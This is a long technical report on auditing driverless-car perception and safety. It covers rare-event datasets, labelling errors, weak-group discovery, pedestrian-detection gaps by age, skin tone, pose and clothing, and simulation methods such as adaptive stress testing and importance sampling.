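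One common remedy is to make mistakes on rare classes count for more in training. Katare and colleagues weighted mistakes on each class in inverse proportion to its share of the labels, so a mistake on a cyclist counted almost nine times as much as one on a pedestrian. They also duplicated rare examples and added rotated and flipped copies, although this gave the model no new cyclists to learn from. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, one detector's average score rose from 37.4% to 45.2% and another's from 49.4% to 51.9%. In a separate comparison, however, the first detector got worse at cars, pedestrians and cyclists, with the cyclist score falling from 47% to 45%.

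### Datasets built for rare events

Work zones are rare in driving data and vary a great deal. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) note in *ROADWork Dataset* that only 19 of the recorded drives in nuScenes include one. Their dataset has 7,416 images from 18 US cities, with labels for 15 kinds of object, such as drums, barriers and arrow boards. Two general-purpose detectors, which look for any object a user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 in average precision on these objects. A standard detector trained on the new data did much better but still poorly, scoring about 30.

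The trained detector also found work zones in older datasets. In BDD100K, a large collection of driving video, it found 411 images of work zones, while one of the general detectors had found 32. A developer may therefore be able to use its own archive to fill a cell that has few examples before sending cars out to record more.

Waymo built a dataset of rare events for testing end-to-end driving models. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long and sorted into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. To measure how rare such events are, the researchers ran their selection software on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. The software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage.

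Training on the rare clips raised the baseline model's score only a little, from 7.14 to 7.22. For each scene, experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model scored well if its path stayed close to a highly rated one. The score measures planning rather than detection, so it doesn't show how many more objects the model would find.

A dataset of rare events can itself have few examples of some kinds of event. *nuReasoning* (2026) presents 20,000 human-verified clips, a large share of them showing work zones, but only 0.4% of the clips, or about 80, received a difficulty score of 9 or 10. The selection process can also miss rare events. Waymo selected clips largely using labels from its own models, which makes it less likely to pick a clip for an object those models missed, though it also chose some clips by hand and searched for others with Gemini. In their searches, Ghosh and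 colleagues count an image as a work zone only if it shows at least three work-zone objects of two kinds, covering a tenth of the picture, so a single worker holding a stop sign would not qualify.

### Places and seasons the data did not sample

The same object can look different in another city. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on labelled images from one US city and tested it on the others. They also tried adapting models with unlabelled images from the new cities. The results still fell well short of a model trained on labels from every city. On a lenient version of average precision, the gap was 5.4 points for cones, 13.8 for barricades and 20.7 for vertical panels, the upright striped markers that line a closed lane. The objects that vary most from place to place may therefore need local labels.

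In another test, adding labelled data city by city raised the score across all cities by 7.4 points. Each new city also added more images, so variety may not explain the whole gain. *DeepUrban* (2026) similarly reports that adding US locations to the training data improved predictions of where road users would go in US scenes.

An auditor can test how well a model transfers between countries by leaving one country out of training. The usual nuScenes test can't measure this because it mixes Boston and Singapore in both training and testing. *CityGen* (2026) sets out a stricter test, in which a model is trained on Singapore alone and evaluated in Boston on detection, segmentation (marking which parts of the scene are road, vehicle and so on) and planning. This model is compared with one trained on both cities. The second model also has more training data, so a fair test of place alone would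 give both models the same number of examples.

Seasons can be missing in the same way. A fleet that records a city from April to October captures no ploughed snowbanks and few dark rush hours. Nearly all the images in the *ROADWork Dataset* show daytime and fair weather, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model will perform well in a work zone at night.

### Labels that are wrong or too coarse

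A cell can contain many images and still train the model badly if labels are missing. Training treats an unlabelled person as background, so if annotators often skip half-hidden pedestrians, adding more images of them can make the model worse at detecting them.

The same mistakes can make a detector's test results look too good. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and annotators label 950 of them. The detector finds 912 of those 950, so its reported miss rate is 4%. If it also misses 40 of the 50 unlabelled people, its true miss rate is 7.8%. The test also counts the 10 unlabelled people the detector found as false alarms. To check for this, a second annotator should relabel a random sample of images, with extra images from thin cells, without seeing the original labels or the model's output.

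Automatic labelling can be weakest on rare objects. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on hand-drawn outlines with training on outlines that a general-purpose tool drew inside human-drawn boxes. Scores were 26.9 points higher with hand-drawn outlines for arrow boards but only 1.2 points higher for workers. For police officers, the automatic outlines did slightly better.

Coarse labels hide differences that matter for driving. Ghosh and colleagues describe a worker who turns a sign from STOP to SLOW as the road opens. Both sides carry the label "temporary traffic control sign", so a detector can label both correctly without indicating to the planner whether to stop. When the researchers split the signs into separate classes by their graphics, the detector scored only 17.6. Pasting extra copies of objects into training images raised the score to 25.0.

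### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. If most pedestrians in the data are on marked crossings, the model may treat the painted stripes as evidence of a person. It then does well on test images of crossings but worse when someone crosses elsewhere.

Planning models can take shortcuts too. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which models got strong planning scores on nuScenes without any camera images, simply by continuing the car's recent movement. A high planning score on nuScenes therefore doesn't show that a model uses the camera images.

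To test for a shortcut, the auditor separates the cue from the object. In the crossing example, the auditor photographs the same people on and off the stripes, at the same distance and in the same light, as well as empty crossings. If the model detects people less reliably when they are off the stripes, or detects people on empty crossings, it is relying on the paint.

### Letting software search for weak groups

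Counting works only for attributes that somebody thought to list. Automatic discovery starts from the model's errors instead. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The software uses these lists to find groups of similar images on which the model has a high error rate. A person or another model then names each group, for example "stop signs in snow". The last step is to collect new images that fit the name and check whether the error rate is high on those too.

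The last step is essential because many of the names turn out to be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students, who wrote 180 hypotheses about where a model was failing. The researchers found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs than on that kind of object in general. Only 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for groups from a tool called Domino, 49% for another called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

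Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the photographs in a group looked consistent. Across both tools, hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses. The photographs showed things like giraffes and broccoli, so the percentages may not carry over to driving, but consistent-looking groups can be misleading there too.

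False patterns arise because the software looks for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of cyclists in all weather. Among 1,000 images of cyclists in snow, it misses 100, and the software may put 20 of those into one group. A viewer sees 20 missed cyclists in snow and blames the snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) notes that when a model does badly on a discovered group, it often does not do badly on the whole category the group is named after. Chance adds more false patterns. If the software tested 1,000 groups and the test wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones, it would report about 50 weaknesses even if none existed.

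An analysis can find a real weakness but misidentify its cause. If people in dark clothing appear mostly in night images, the analysis may attribute errors to the clothing when the darkness caused them. Comparing similar pedestrians who differ in only one attribute helps to separate these effects. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) applies this idea to pedestrians in a driving dataset.

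Without a complete list of a real car's blind spots, nobody can calculate what share of a tool's findings are false, as *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out. Researchers therefore often test the tools on planted weaknesses. *Domino* (2022), which introduced the tool of that name, plants some by making an object and an unrelated cue appear together more often than usual.

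*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids vague names by starting from a fixed list of attributes based on the operating domain. A general image model tags each pedestrian, and software searches the tags for groups with high error. The tags are unreliable; in one street dataset, the tagging model recognised only about 23% of the people in bright clothing.

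The researchers partly correct for this by checking 60 images per attribute by hand. Let p be the share of tagged images that truly have the attribute, and q the share of untagged images that truly lack it. If the detector's error rate is a on tagged images and b on untagged ones, the estimated true error rate for the attribute is (aq − b(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1). Suppose the attribute is carrying an umbrella, with p = 0.6, q = 0.95, a = 25% and b = 10%. The corrected error rate is about 36%, so tagging errors had made the measured rate too low. The formula assumes that the detector and the tagging model fail independently, which is doubtful for blurred images that are hard for both.

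Bad tags can also create an apparent weakness where none exists. In a test on celebrity portraits, the uncorrected search ranked pale-skinned people in hats as the worst group. The tagging model was poor at recognising pale skin, and the correction discarded that group. Hats were a real problem, though. When measured with accurate tags, the model being tested failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people, probably because it took the hat for the main object.

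On BDD100K, the same method found a group of pedestrians that a standard detector missed about 22% of the time, roughly 16 percentage points above its average. The group made up 14% of the pedestrians. Partial concealment, clothing colour and skin colour recurred among the weak groups in both BDD100K and a second street dataset, though skin colour needs a separate, careful measurement. The researchers searched only single attributes and pairs, so they could have missed a gap that appears only in a combination of three.

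### When the data are secret

An outsider who can run the model can still look for weak groups. The method of Gannamaneni and colleagues needs labelled test images and the model's errors, but not the training data. An outsider can therefore use it on published models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo. For a closed system, the outsider has to test the whole car on a track or get results from the company.

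Public footage can help decide what to test. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) indexes about 36,200 hours of ordinary dashcam video from 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories, with human labels for day and night. A city official could use it to list local vehicles, signs and street layouts that a developer from elsewhere may not have sampled. The object labels come from software, so counts of unusual objects need checking by eye. The videos are also not a random sample of driving, because people chose what to upload to YouTube.

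A developer can disclose a good deal without releasing any images. A regulator or city can ask for:

- the number of separate people or events in each cell of the operating domain, including combinations of three
- the full list of object classes and the instructions given to annotators
- the results of an independent relabelling of a random sample
- the miss rate in a city that the developer kept out of training
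- the date and place of recording, at least by city and month.

The last item matters even for public data. Waymo replaced the city names in *WOD-E2E* with letters, so an official can't tell whether their own city is included. If a company refuses to provide counts, the outsider can treat the cells as unknown and ask for a test in each dangerous one. A high miss rate in a test would be enough reason to keep the car out of those conditions until the developer fixes the problem, even though it would not show whether the data or the sensors caused the misses.

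## Measuring whether some people are detected less reliably

A fairness test of pedestrian detection compares a detector's miss rates for different groups of people, such as children and adults. The arithmetic is the same as in a data audit, but the result is harder to interpret because the groups differ in several ways at once. Children are shorter than adults, and they may also be out at different hours and on different streets. A gap in miss rates shows that the detector did worse on one group in those images, but not why. One widely reported gap disappeared when the researchers revised their paper.

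### Choosing and labelling the groups

The tester should choose the groups before looking at the results, since anyone who compares enough groups will find a gap by chance. Annotators must also be able to recognise each group in an image. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), two people independently labelled age and gender, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, where 0 means agreement no more often than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The annotators labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the people a detector is most likely to miss.

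The labels describe how people look in the image, which may not match who they are. Skin tone is the hardest to label because light changes how skin looks. For this reason, annotators of the dataset used in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) can mark a range on a ten-shade scale. If annotators tend to label people in dim images as darker-skinned, errors caused by the darkness will appear to be caused by skin tone.

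A person usually counts as detected if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. The tester then subtracts one group's miss rate from the other's. False alarms can't normally be compared by group, because a box drawn around a shadow, for example, contains no person to assign to a group.

The gap also depends on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a detector called F2DNet on people standing with their legs together and people with their legs apart or bent. It missed the first group 2.9 percentage points more often at a threshold of 0.25, and 10.8 points more often at 0.75.

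### How many people the test needs

Suppose a detector's true miss rates for two groups are p₁ and p₂. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding the gap if it is real (the power). If the two rates are 20% and 30%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the squared gap is 0.01, so n is about 290.

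| Miss rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 24% and 44% | 84 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |

A good detector is harder to test for differences between groups than a poor one. If it misses 3% of one group and 2% of another, it misses the first group one and a half times as often, but a test with 500 people in each group would probably not find the difference.

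As in a data audit, these numbers refer to separate people, because a detector that misses someone in one image will often miss them in the next. To correct for repeated images of the same person, the tester divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is the number of images per person, and r measures how similar the results for one person are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 29 people appear in ten images each and r is 0.5, the 290 images provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

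### The early studies

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 methods, most of them older than today's neural networks, on 589 labelled pedestrians. Twenty-seven of the methods, including the 24 most accurate, missed children more often than adults. The average gap was about 4 percentage points overall and 7 among the 24 most accurate. Twenty-four of the 33 methods missed women more often than men, but the gap was only about 1 point and was not statistically significant.

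Only about 41 of the pedestrians, or 7%, were children. The significance test treated the 33 methods as independent evidence, although they were all tested on the same children. A few children who were hard to see could have raised the miss rate for most of the methods.

Brandão also found that the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet detected more children than the next-best method did. A buyer who picked the detector with the smallest gap between adults and children could therefore get one that misses more children.

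*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided pedestrians in the BDD100K driving dataset into lighter and darker groups by skin tone. It reported that detectors did worse on the darker group, and that neither time of day nor partial concealment explained the difference. The study used only one dataset, and later evidence on skin tone is mixed.

### Eight detectors on four datasets

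In a much larger test, Li and colleagues ran four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, one of which contained only night scenes. The age comparison used 19,524 adults and 591 children.

In the final preprint of the study, the eight detectors missed about 44% of the children on average and about 24% of the adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. Every detector missed a larger share of the children. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 26% of the children and 5% of the adults, while PRNet missed 61% and 44%. With 591 children in the test, gaps of this size are far too large to be chance. The researchers also repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap barely changed, so the uneven group sizes in the test didn't create it. A shortage of children in the training data could still be a cause, because the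 detectors stayed the same.

In the 2023 version, the detectors' average miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults, and from 44% to 68% for children. The gap between adults and children grew from 22 to 27 points. The night dataset contained only 68 children, so a single detector's miss rate for them is uncertain by about 11 points either way. That sample is large enough to show that the detectors missed children more often than adults at night, but too small to show that the gap is wider at night than by day.

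The same version found almost no difference between men and women by day. At night the detectors missed 40.1% of the women and 36.6% of the men. All eight detectors missed a larger share of the women, six of them by a statistically significant margin. The night dataset also had more than 1,200 people of each gender, so this result has stronger statistical support than the change in the age gap. The cause is unclear, since the women may have been shorter in the image or dressed differently.

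The four pedestrian detectors' average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of the detectors no longer had a significant age gap in wet weather, though they call the improvement marginal. The loss of significance probably reflects a small sample. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 children. PRNet's gap lost its significance even though it grew from 20.4 to 21.7 points.

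### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The 2023 version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. The paper's original title was based on this finding. King's College London publicized it in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and attributed the gap to training data with too few dark-skinned people. In the final preprint, the detectors instead missed light-skinned people more often, by 0.44 percentage points. The study was published in a journal in 2025 under a new title, *Bias behind the wheel*.

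The original table already gave reasons for doubt. Nearly all of the gap came from two general detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points, while the other six averaged about a quarter of a point. Both also had the same miss rate for dark-skinned people, 38.78%, which is unlikely for different detectors and suggests a processing error. In the final preprint, both missed only 2% to 5% of dark-skinned people at each of three levels of image contrast. The results for children also changed for all four general detectors but not for the four pedestrian detectors.

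The 7.5-point figure is no longer a current finding, but the revision doesn't prove that detectors treat all skin tones equally. It is based on 789 dark-skinned people from a single dataset, and gaps in individual detectors can cancel out in an average. The age gap barely changed in the revision.

### Height in the image and distance

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to size, because they found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. A tester can check this explanation by sorting people into bands by their height in pixels and comparing the age groups within each band. In this invented example, the overall gap is 17 points.

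| Height in the image | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 80 pixels | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 126 of 300 (42%) |
| Over 80 pixels | 300 of 3,000 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| All | 700 of 4,000 (17.5%) | 138 of 400 (34.5%) |

Within each band the gap is only 2 points, so size explains most of the difference. But that gap understates the risk to children, because matching by pixel height compares near children with more distant adults. A 1.1-metre child at 20 metres appears about as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. At the same distance, the child would appear smaller than the adult, and the matching removes this disadvantage.

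The tester should make both comparisons. Matching by pixel height helps a developer find the cause, because any remaining gap suggests a cause other than size, such as the way children move or too few children in the training data. Matching by distance from the car shows whether the detector finds a child as early as it finds an adult, which matters more for safety.

Pathiraja and colleagues tested the effect of distance in a driving simulator, where they could fill a town with one type of pedestrian and change only the fog. Their detector did worse on small bodies, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The difference in the detector's confidence between small and large bodies disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. The skin-tone result is weak because the study had only one simulated figure for each skin tone.

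The largest gap in detection rates between body-size groups fell from 9.45 percentage points in clear air to 4.95 in the densest fog. This was not an improvement, because detection got worse for everyone in fog. Fairness results should always include each group's miss rate as well as the difference between groups.

### Pose and concealment

Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured what posture and hidden body parts do to detection. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with labels for the direction each person faced and for 17 points on the body, such as knees and wrists. Software used these points to classify each person's legs and elbows, and eight detectors processed the images. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors on average missed:

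- people with straight legs close together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent
- people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow
- people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away.

The side view matters because a person crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. People with their legs together are often standing still, perhaps waiting at a kerb. The researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap stayed in the same direction and changed by less than 1.5 points, so small size in the image doesn't explain these results.

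Hidden body parts had a bigger effect. Hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These effects overlap, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too. A parked car can also hide most of a small child, so a test that leaves out half-hidden people probably understates the risk to children.

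With almost 200,000 people, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap regardless of the number of people. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, it equals 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂), with the angles in radians. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.16 for leg position and about 0.55 for a hidden ankle, so concealment deserves attention before posture.

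Further training on pedestrians cut the leg-position gap of one general detector, YOLOv12-S, from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps in this study, which suggests that better detection and smaller gaps can go together.

### Light, and who else is in the picture

Images of different groups may also differ in lighting and background. Pathiraja and colleagues showed how much this can affect results by analysing one set of photographs in several ways. On the full set, their detector did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest, and artificially darkening the images made it worse for everyone. When they used 1,000 images for each skin tone, the detector still found lighter-skinned people more often, but its confidence was not clearly higher for them.

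The researchers then kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone. This reversed the result. The detector now found darker-skinned people more reliably, although it was more confident when it correctly found lighter-skinned people. The researchers suspect that the mix of people in a picture affects how the detector distributes its boxes. Because the gap changes direction with the choice of photographs, it isn't good evidence about how skin tone itself affects detection.

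In scenes labeled as having dim natural light, the detector performed about equally for lighter and darker skin, but in well-lit scenes it performed better for lighter skin. This is the opposite of what one would expect if darker skin were simply harder to detect at night. Testers should therefore compare groups separately in each kind of light and check that the finding holds on a second dataset.

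### Clothing, tested on production cars

The best evidence on how clothing affects detection comes from tests of whole cars. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reported track tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Three 2023 models drove at 40 kilometres an hour towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips placed to show limb movement. The researchers also varied the street lighting.

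The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. With the mannequin in black, low beams on and no street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 30% and the Honda didn't slow at all. With high beams, the Mazda cut its speed by 68% and the Honda by 40%. When the mannequin wore the reflective strips, neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person, so they may give road workers a false sense of security around these cars.

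The tests measured braking, so they can't show whether the Honda and Mazda failed to detect the mannequin or detected it but didn't brake. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate, or that the detection software may be too sensitive to changes in people's appearance at night. The Forester's results show that equipment already on sale could do the task. All three are driver-assistance systems, and the results don't apply to driverless cars with other sensors.

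The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in an earlier IIHS night test, according to Carrier Management (2025). The adult and child dummies in that standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a good rating is weak evidence of how well a system detects people in other clothing. Crash records show that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

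### Wheelchairs and other mobility aids

Li and colleagues left disability out because annotators can't identify it consistently in images from a car. That is true of many disabilities, but a wheelchair, a walking frame or a white cane is often visible. Images of people using these aids are rare in ordinary driving data, so a track test is more practical than waiting to collect enough of them.

The tester can record the same people walking and using a wheelchair on the same route, at the same distances and in the same light. For safety, the tester should park the car or use dummies instead of people. This design removes differences in clothing and skin tone, and it needs fewer people than comparing walkers with different people who use wheelchairs. Suppose that in 200 matched pairs of passes, the detector misses only the wheelchair pass in 30 pairs and only the walking pass in 10. The gap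 in miss rates is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. If walking and wheelchair use were equally difficult for the detector, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance in about 1 test in 500, assuming the pairs are independent.

The tester should also record the class the detector assigns. A detector that labels a wheelchair user as a cyclist has found the person, but the car may predict the wrong path for them. The tester should also choose the labelling rule carefully, because if annotators draw the box around the person and the chair while the detector outlines only the person, the overlap may fall below half, and the test will count a correct detection as a miss.

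### Whether commercial cars share these gaps

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, acknowledged in the King's College London press release that manufacturers don't disclose their pedestrian-detection software. But because it is usually built on the same open-source systems, she said, "we can be quite sure" that it has the same biases.

Her argument is plausible for children, since a small person fills fewer pixels in any camera image and all eight detectors had the gap. But detectors with the same basic design can have different miss rates, because a manufacturer may train its network on far more data and use a different threshold. The Forester and the CR-V show how widely products on sale can differ. For skin tone, most of the evidence for her argument is gone, because the average gap in the open-source detectors disappeared in the revision.

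Lidar and radar should reduce any effect of skin tone, because they don't depend on visible colour. They don't remove the effect of size. A 1.1-metre child has roughly 40% of the silhouette area of a 1.7-metre adult with the same proportions, and so returns about 40% as many lidar points at the same distance. Brandão points out that lidar data can be biased as well, and that a car sees the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, which gives it more chances to detect them. (Whether those chances come early enough depends on speed and distance.)

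None of these studies measured a driverless car's miss rates by age, skin tone or disability. An outsider can't calculate them from street footage, because the footage doesn't show what the car detected. A track test with child and adult dummies can compare how early a car brakes for each, but it can't show whether a difference comes from detection or planning. To compare detection alone, a regulator would need the company's own detection results for each group at fixed distances, by day and at night, with the number of different people each figure is based on.

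## Searching for failures nobody has listed

Checks for problems with weather, training data and particular groups of people all start from a list of what to test. Automatic searches for groups of labelled data on which the system performs poorly depend less on a list, but they cover only what someone has recorded and labelled. A car can also fail in a situation that nobody thought to list. ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise when no part is broken, requires developers to look for such situations.

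The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) traces these hazards to a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit in the system's capability. The insufficiency becomes dangerous when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. The standard doesn't cover cybersecurity threats, so an assessor worried about deliberate deception also needs tests for that.

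*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four areas the standard sorts driving scenarios into. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a marked crossing by day, whom the car detects in every test | Area 2: a cyclist on a rainy night, whom the car often misses in tests |
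| Unknown | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody has tested and the car would handle | Area 3: a person carrying a large mirror, whom nobody has tested and the car would miss |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the usual route. A simulated failure reveals an area 3 scenario, which then belongs in area 2, and engineers move it to area 1 by reducing the risk to an acceptable level. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developer. Something that residents of a city see every week can be in area 3 for a company from elsewhere. (The standard itself may change, since ISO began studying a working draft of a new edition on 3 July 2026.)

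### Simulation that steers towards a crash

Ordinary simulated driving is an inefficient way to find failures. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million. Search software therefore alters the simulated world to find failures faster. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals for this search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is.

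Someone first has to define what the software may change. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains the usual levels of detail for describing a scenario. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind a van. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, for example a walking speed of 0.5 to 3 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value. The software searches the concrete scenarios within those ranges, so in this example it would never try someone on an electric scooter at 7 metres per second.

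Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out a method for finding the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high score. For a car, the steps are roughly these:

1. Put the driving software in a simulated scene, with a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor misjudging a distance.
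2. At each time step, let the search software choose the disturbances and the car respond.
3. Give the run a large reward if the car crashes, and deduct points for every unlikely disturbance.
4. Repeat many times, shifting the choices towards those that scored well.
5. Keep the crashes that needed the least unlikely disturbances.

The deductions use logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A crash that needs three independent 1-in-50 disturbances has a probability of 1 in 125,000, so the search ranks it above a crash that needs a single one-in-a-million sensor error.

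Lee demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and used deep neural networks to find failures that were more likely to occur than those found with the earlier search technique. It left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians for future work.

The typical false result is a crash that no driver could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original method tends to find these crashes, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures. An assessor should ask how many kinds of failure a search found, and in how many a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

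### Making a rare event common, then correcting for it

A steered search produces far more crashes than real traffic would, so its raw crash count says nothing about risk. Importance sampling corrects for this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives the estimate as

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × P(crash | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, xᵢ is what happened in run i, and the last term is the chance of a crash in that run, which is 1 or 0 if the tester observes the outcome. The weight W is the probability of the events in run i in real traffic divided by their probability in the test.

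Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 of every 10,000 trips, and the car hits 2% of those pedestrians. The true crash rate is 2 per million trips. Estimating it with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, which would require 50 million ordinary runs. The tester instead makes the pedestrian step out in half the runs and gives each run where that happens a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

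| | Ordinary sampling | Accelerated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1 run in 10,000 | 1 run in 2 |
| Car crashes | 2 runs in a million | 1 run in 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Runs needed | 50 million | 9,900 |

In 9,900 runs the car crashes about 99 times, and 99 × 0.0002 / 9,900 gives the same 2 per million. The tester needed about 5,000 times fewer runs to get this answer.

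The estimate can be precise but wrong. Suppose the car also crashes once in 100,000 trips for a reason nobody has listed. The true rate is then 12 per million, but there is a 91% chance that none of the 9,900 runs contains such a crash, in which case the estimate will still be about 2 per million. The estimate will also be five times too low if pedestrians step out five times as often as assumed.

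Choosing which events to make common is therefore the hard part. *Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part I* does this by picking out the vehicle most likely to endanger the car at each moment. It multiplies how often real drivers make a manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre causes a crash. To estimate that chance, it uses a model of human driving in place of the car under test. This makes sense for failures that self-driving cars and human drivers share, but it may neglect a harmless-looking manoeuvre that only a machine would misread.

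Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of sampling in *TeraSim* to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. Their simulator imitates real traffic and adds hazards, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. After about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours, they estimated that Autoware would crash 4.16 times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver.

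However, the simulator gave Autoware's planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The estimate therefore excludes perception errors, and the test could not have found a blind spot in the sensors or the detector. The crashes also need to be sorted by cause. In one demonstration, another car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which stopped, moved off slowly and was hit from behind. Sun and colleagues say the Autoware vehicle was not the main cause, though its hesitation contributed.

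### Scenarios written by generative models

A language model can propose situations that don't fit a fixed set of numerical ranges. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulated road users that follow written instructions. The researchers wrote instructions for more than 50 types of scenario, each with one to eight of these road users, and placed each type in three to five recorded street scenes, which produced over 230 scenarios for testing planners. Some test whether the car avoids a collision, and others test decisions such as whether to obey a police officer directing traffic. People designed each type by hand, so the method mostly creates variations on their ideas rather than finding new ones.

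The typical false result in this kind of search is an impossible or extremely rare scene. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies three biases in existing crash simulations, in how road users behave, how vehicles move, and how common each kind of scene is. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. That should make the crashes more believable, but it draws the search towards kinds of crash that are already on record.

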